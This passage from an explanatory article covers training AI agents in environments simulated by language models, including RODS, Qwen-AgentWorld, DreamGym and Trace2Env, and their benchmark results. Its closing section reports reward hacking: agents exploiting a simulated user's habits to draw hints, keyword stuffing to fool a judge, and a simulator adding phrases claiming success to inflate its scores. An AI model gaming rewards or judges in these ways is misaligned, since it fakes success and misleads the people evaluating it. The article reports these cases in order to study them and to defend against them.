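4. A generated task leaves the pool when its average reward rises above 0.95 or falls below 0.20. If the pool is too large, tasks with averages furthest from 0.5 leave first.

The 400 original tasks always stay in the training set. On 400 test tasks, a four-billion-parameter model scored 56.0%, versus 50.0% when trained only on the original tasks, a difference of 24 tasks. Choosing the starting tasks at random gave 51.25%, so most of the gain came from choosing tasks of the right difficulty. Never retiring tasks gave 52.6%.

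A similar model trained on 17,000 tasks prepared in advance scored 56.5%. RODS nearly matched it with about 800 tasks in use at a time, but needed a separate cluster of eight GPUs to run the model that wrote the tasks.

### A language model in place of the environment

In RODS, ordinary code still responds to the agent's actions. Other researchers replace the environment with a second language model, which reads the history and the agent's latest action and writes what the environment would return.

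The history may not show every change. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that deletes a file. The terminal prints nothing, but an attempt to read the file many turns later must produce an error. The paper's system, Trace2Env, keeps an explicit record of such changes and uses rules and examples extracted from logs of real interactions.

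In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two models, with 35 and 397 billion parameters, to simulate seven kinds of environment: external tools, web search, command-line terminals, software projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. The simulators represent graphical screens as structured text. They learned from more than 10 million real interaction trajectories in three stages:

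1. In *continual pre-training*, the model learns to predict the environment's responses, and also reads specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Responses that merely echo the request have little weight.
2. In *supervised fine-tuning*, 7,094 examples teach it to reason in writing before it predicts a response.
3. In *reinforcement learning*, it earns rewards for accurate predictions. A language-model judge's scores and the results of checking programs count in a ratio of nine to one.

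In May 2026, *EnvSimBench* noted that nobody had systematically measured how faithful such simulators were. Zuo and colleagues published their own test a month later, using 2,170 samples from real interactions. A judge compares each simulated response with the real one and scores it from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality. The contents of a file the agent has written must match exactly, but an arbitrary process number only has to be plausible.

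Rescaled to 0–100, the larger model's average score was 58.71, compared with 54.74 for its base model and 58.25 for GPT-5.4. It did worst on web search, scoring 37.82. Every prediction in this test follows a real history, so the scores do not measure how errors build up when a simulator continues from its own responses.

### Training agents in Qwen-AgentWorld

Zuo and colleagues report that training in simulation produced better agents than training in a real environment. They compared the two on WideSearch, a benchmark in which agents gather facts from the web into tables. The starting model scored 34.0%. Within 60 training steps, it reached 50.3% when trained with simulated search and 45.6% when trained with a live search engine.

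The simulation was useful because it differed from real search. The researchers instructed the simulator to leave complete answers out of its search snippets, so the agent had to open the pages. It learned to open pages about 4 times per task, up from 2.5, whereas the agent with live search dropped to 1.5. The facts were also fictional, so the agent could not answer from memory or mistake invented facts for real ones.

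This single comparison supports the conclusion that a simulator can teach a particular skill more effectively if its designers make that skill necessary, but not that simulation is generally better. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) reports another case in which simulation did better, on a benchmark of office tasks, and suggests that simulated responses gave a more consistent training signal than a noisy real environment.

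Simulation without detailed instructions helped much less on two benchmarks of tool use:

| Benchmark | Before training | Ordinary simulation | Simulation with control instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |

The control instructions added difficulties, such as intermittent errors and incomplete results. They also specified what the simulated tools should return and what final state counted as success. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better information rather than from harder practice.

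The simulator's own training also affected the results. An agent for everyday computer work improved its score on one benchmark from 47.9 to 55.0 after practicing in 4,000 environments simulated by a model trained for that purpose. With a general-purpose Qwen model as the simulator, the agent scored 47.8.

Learning to predict environments can also improve an agent directly. One model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 33.25 to 39.55 after it was trained only to predict environments' responses. Learning to predict video had similarly improved Dreamer 4's imitation policy.

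### DreamGym's results

Chen and colleagues' DreamGym uses a smaller simulator with eight billion parameters. The simulator predicts a simplified text version of the next state and decides whether the agent has succeeded. Before each prediction, it retrieves similar experiences from a replay buffer. Without this buffer, the success rate on WebShop, a simulated online shop, fell from 63.9% to 59.2%. DreamGym also writes variations on tasks that the agent solves about half the time, much as RODS does.

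The table shows success rates for a Llama 3.1 8B agent trained with GRPO. ALFWorld is a set of household tasks described in text.

| Where the agent trained | Real transitions | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real environment | 80,000 | 65.0% | 70.9% | 6.1% |
| DreamGym | 0 | 63.9% | 66.3% | 9.1% |
| DreamGym, then real environment | 5,000 | 75.0% | 75.9% | 9.7% |

A simulated warm-up followed by 5,000 real transitions beat 80,000 real transitions in all three environments. The advantage on ALFWorld was often small or absent, however, with other base models and with PPO.

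The zero in the table excludes the data used to train the simulator, which for WebShop was 3,600 recorded trajectories, or about 36,000 transitions at ten steps each. The WebArena results are also less impressive than the paper's claim of an improvement of over 30% suggests. That figure must be relative, since no agent succeeded on more than 14.5% of the tasks. On the 165 test tasks, the rise from 6.1% to 9.1% means the agent solved 15 tasks instead of 10.

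### How far the analogy with Dyna holds

Both systems follow Dyna's basic plan, with a language model as the learned model. Chen and colleagues also prove a lower bound on improvement in the real environment, which resembles the simulation lemma and is just as loose. With γ = 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1 and a transition error of 0.01, the bound subtracts 396 from the imagined gain, although no return can exceed 100.

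Dyna-Q's model starts empty and changes after every real step. A language model used as a simulator has already learned a lot about how computers and websites behave, so it can often predict the result of a command that is missing from the logs. But it usually stays fixed while the agent trains. DreamGym keeps adding trajectories to its buffer, but its simulator generates them, so they cannot reveal the simulator's mistakes. Zuo and colleagues leave training the agent and simulator together to future work.

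An agent in a fixed simulator is in much the same position as one that learns offline from a log. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* uses the term *hallucination drift* for cases where the agent explores states missing from the simulator's training data and the simulator's responses stop resembling any real environment. Long rollouts increase the risk. MBPO generates rollouts of at most 25 steps from real states, while Zuo and colleagues' agents could continue for up to 50 turns from the start of a task.

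The rewards also differ. Dyna's model learns from rewards that the environment measured, but a simulated purchase has no real result to measure, so a language model often has to judge whether the agent succeeded. The agent may then learn to get high ratings from the language model without succeeding at the task.

### Evidence of exploitation and checks in real environments

*LOGIGEN* (2026) provides direct evidence that agents exploit simulators. It trained agents to help a user simulated by a language model. When the simulated user's replies were almost deterministic, at a temperature of 0.1, the agent's training reward kept rising while its score on a separate benchmark fell. The agent had adapted to the habits of one language model, for example by using phrases that drew extra hints. Performance did not drop at a temperature of 1.0. Extra randomness had similarly helped Ha and Schmidhuber's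 Doom agent.

Judges have similar weaknesses. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that repeatedly rewrote an agent's instructions to raise a judge's score. The judge gave higher scores to explanations that contained certain keywords, and the program exploited this by making the agent put them in every explanation. The score rose, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects in code. The judge had agreed with human labels 80% of the time on the 15 directories the researchers used to tune it, but only 51.9% of the time on the full set of 54 repositories.

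A simulator can also learn to exploit the judge that scores it during training. During reinforcement learning, Zuo and colleagues' model began adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" to its predictions, which raised its scores without making it more accurate. In response, they checked some predictions with programs and required exact matches where the correct response was certain.

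Zuo et al. and Chen et al. tested their trained agents outside the simulator. On Tool Decathlon and MCPMark, programs check the results of the agent's actions in real software, so an agent cannot score well just by fooling a simulator. These tests show that some of what the agents learned carried over to real software, but they don't measure how much of the apparent progress in simulation was false.

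*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) defines the sim-to-real gap as the policy's score in simulation minus its score on the same metric in reality. It attributes the gap to differences in observations, actions, transitions and rewards. An agent can improve in both settings while the gap widens, so a higher score in reality does not rule out exploitation of the simulator.

Long and colleagues let an agent act in a simulator, then repeated its actions in the real environment to see whether each was still valid. In two text-based games, actions chosen in Trace2Env remained valid more often than those chosen in simulators that relied on a prompt alone. This check can detect when a simulator no longer reflects that a file was deleted, but it requires access to the real environment, which is often unavailable when a simulator would be most useful.
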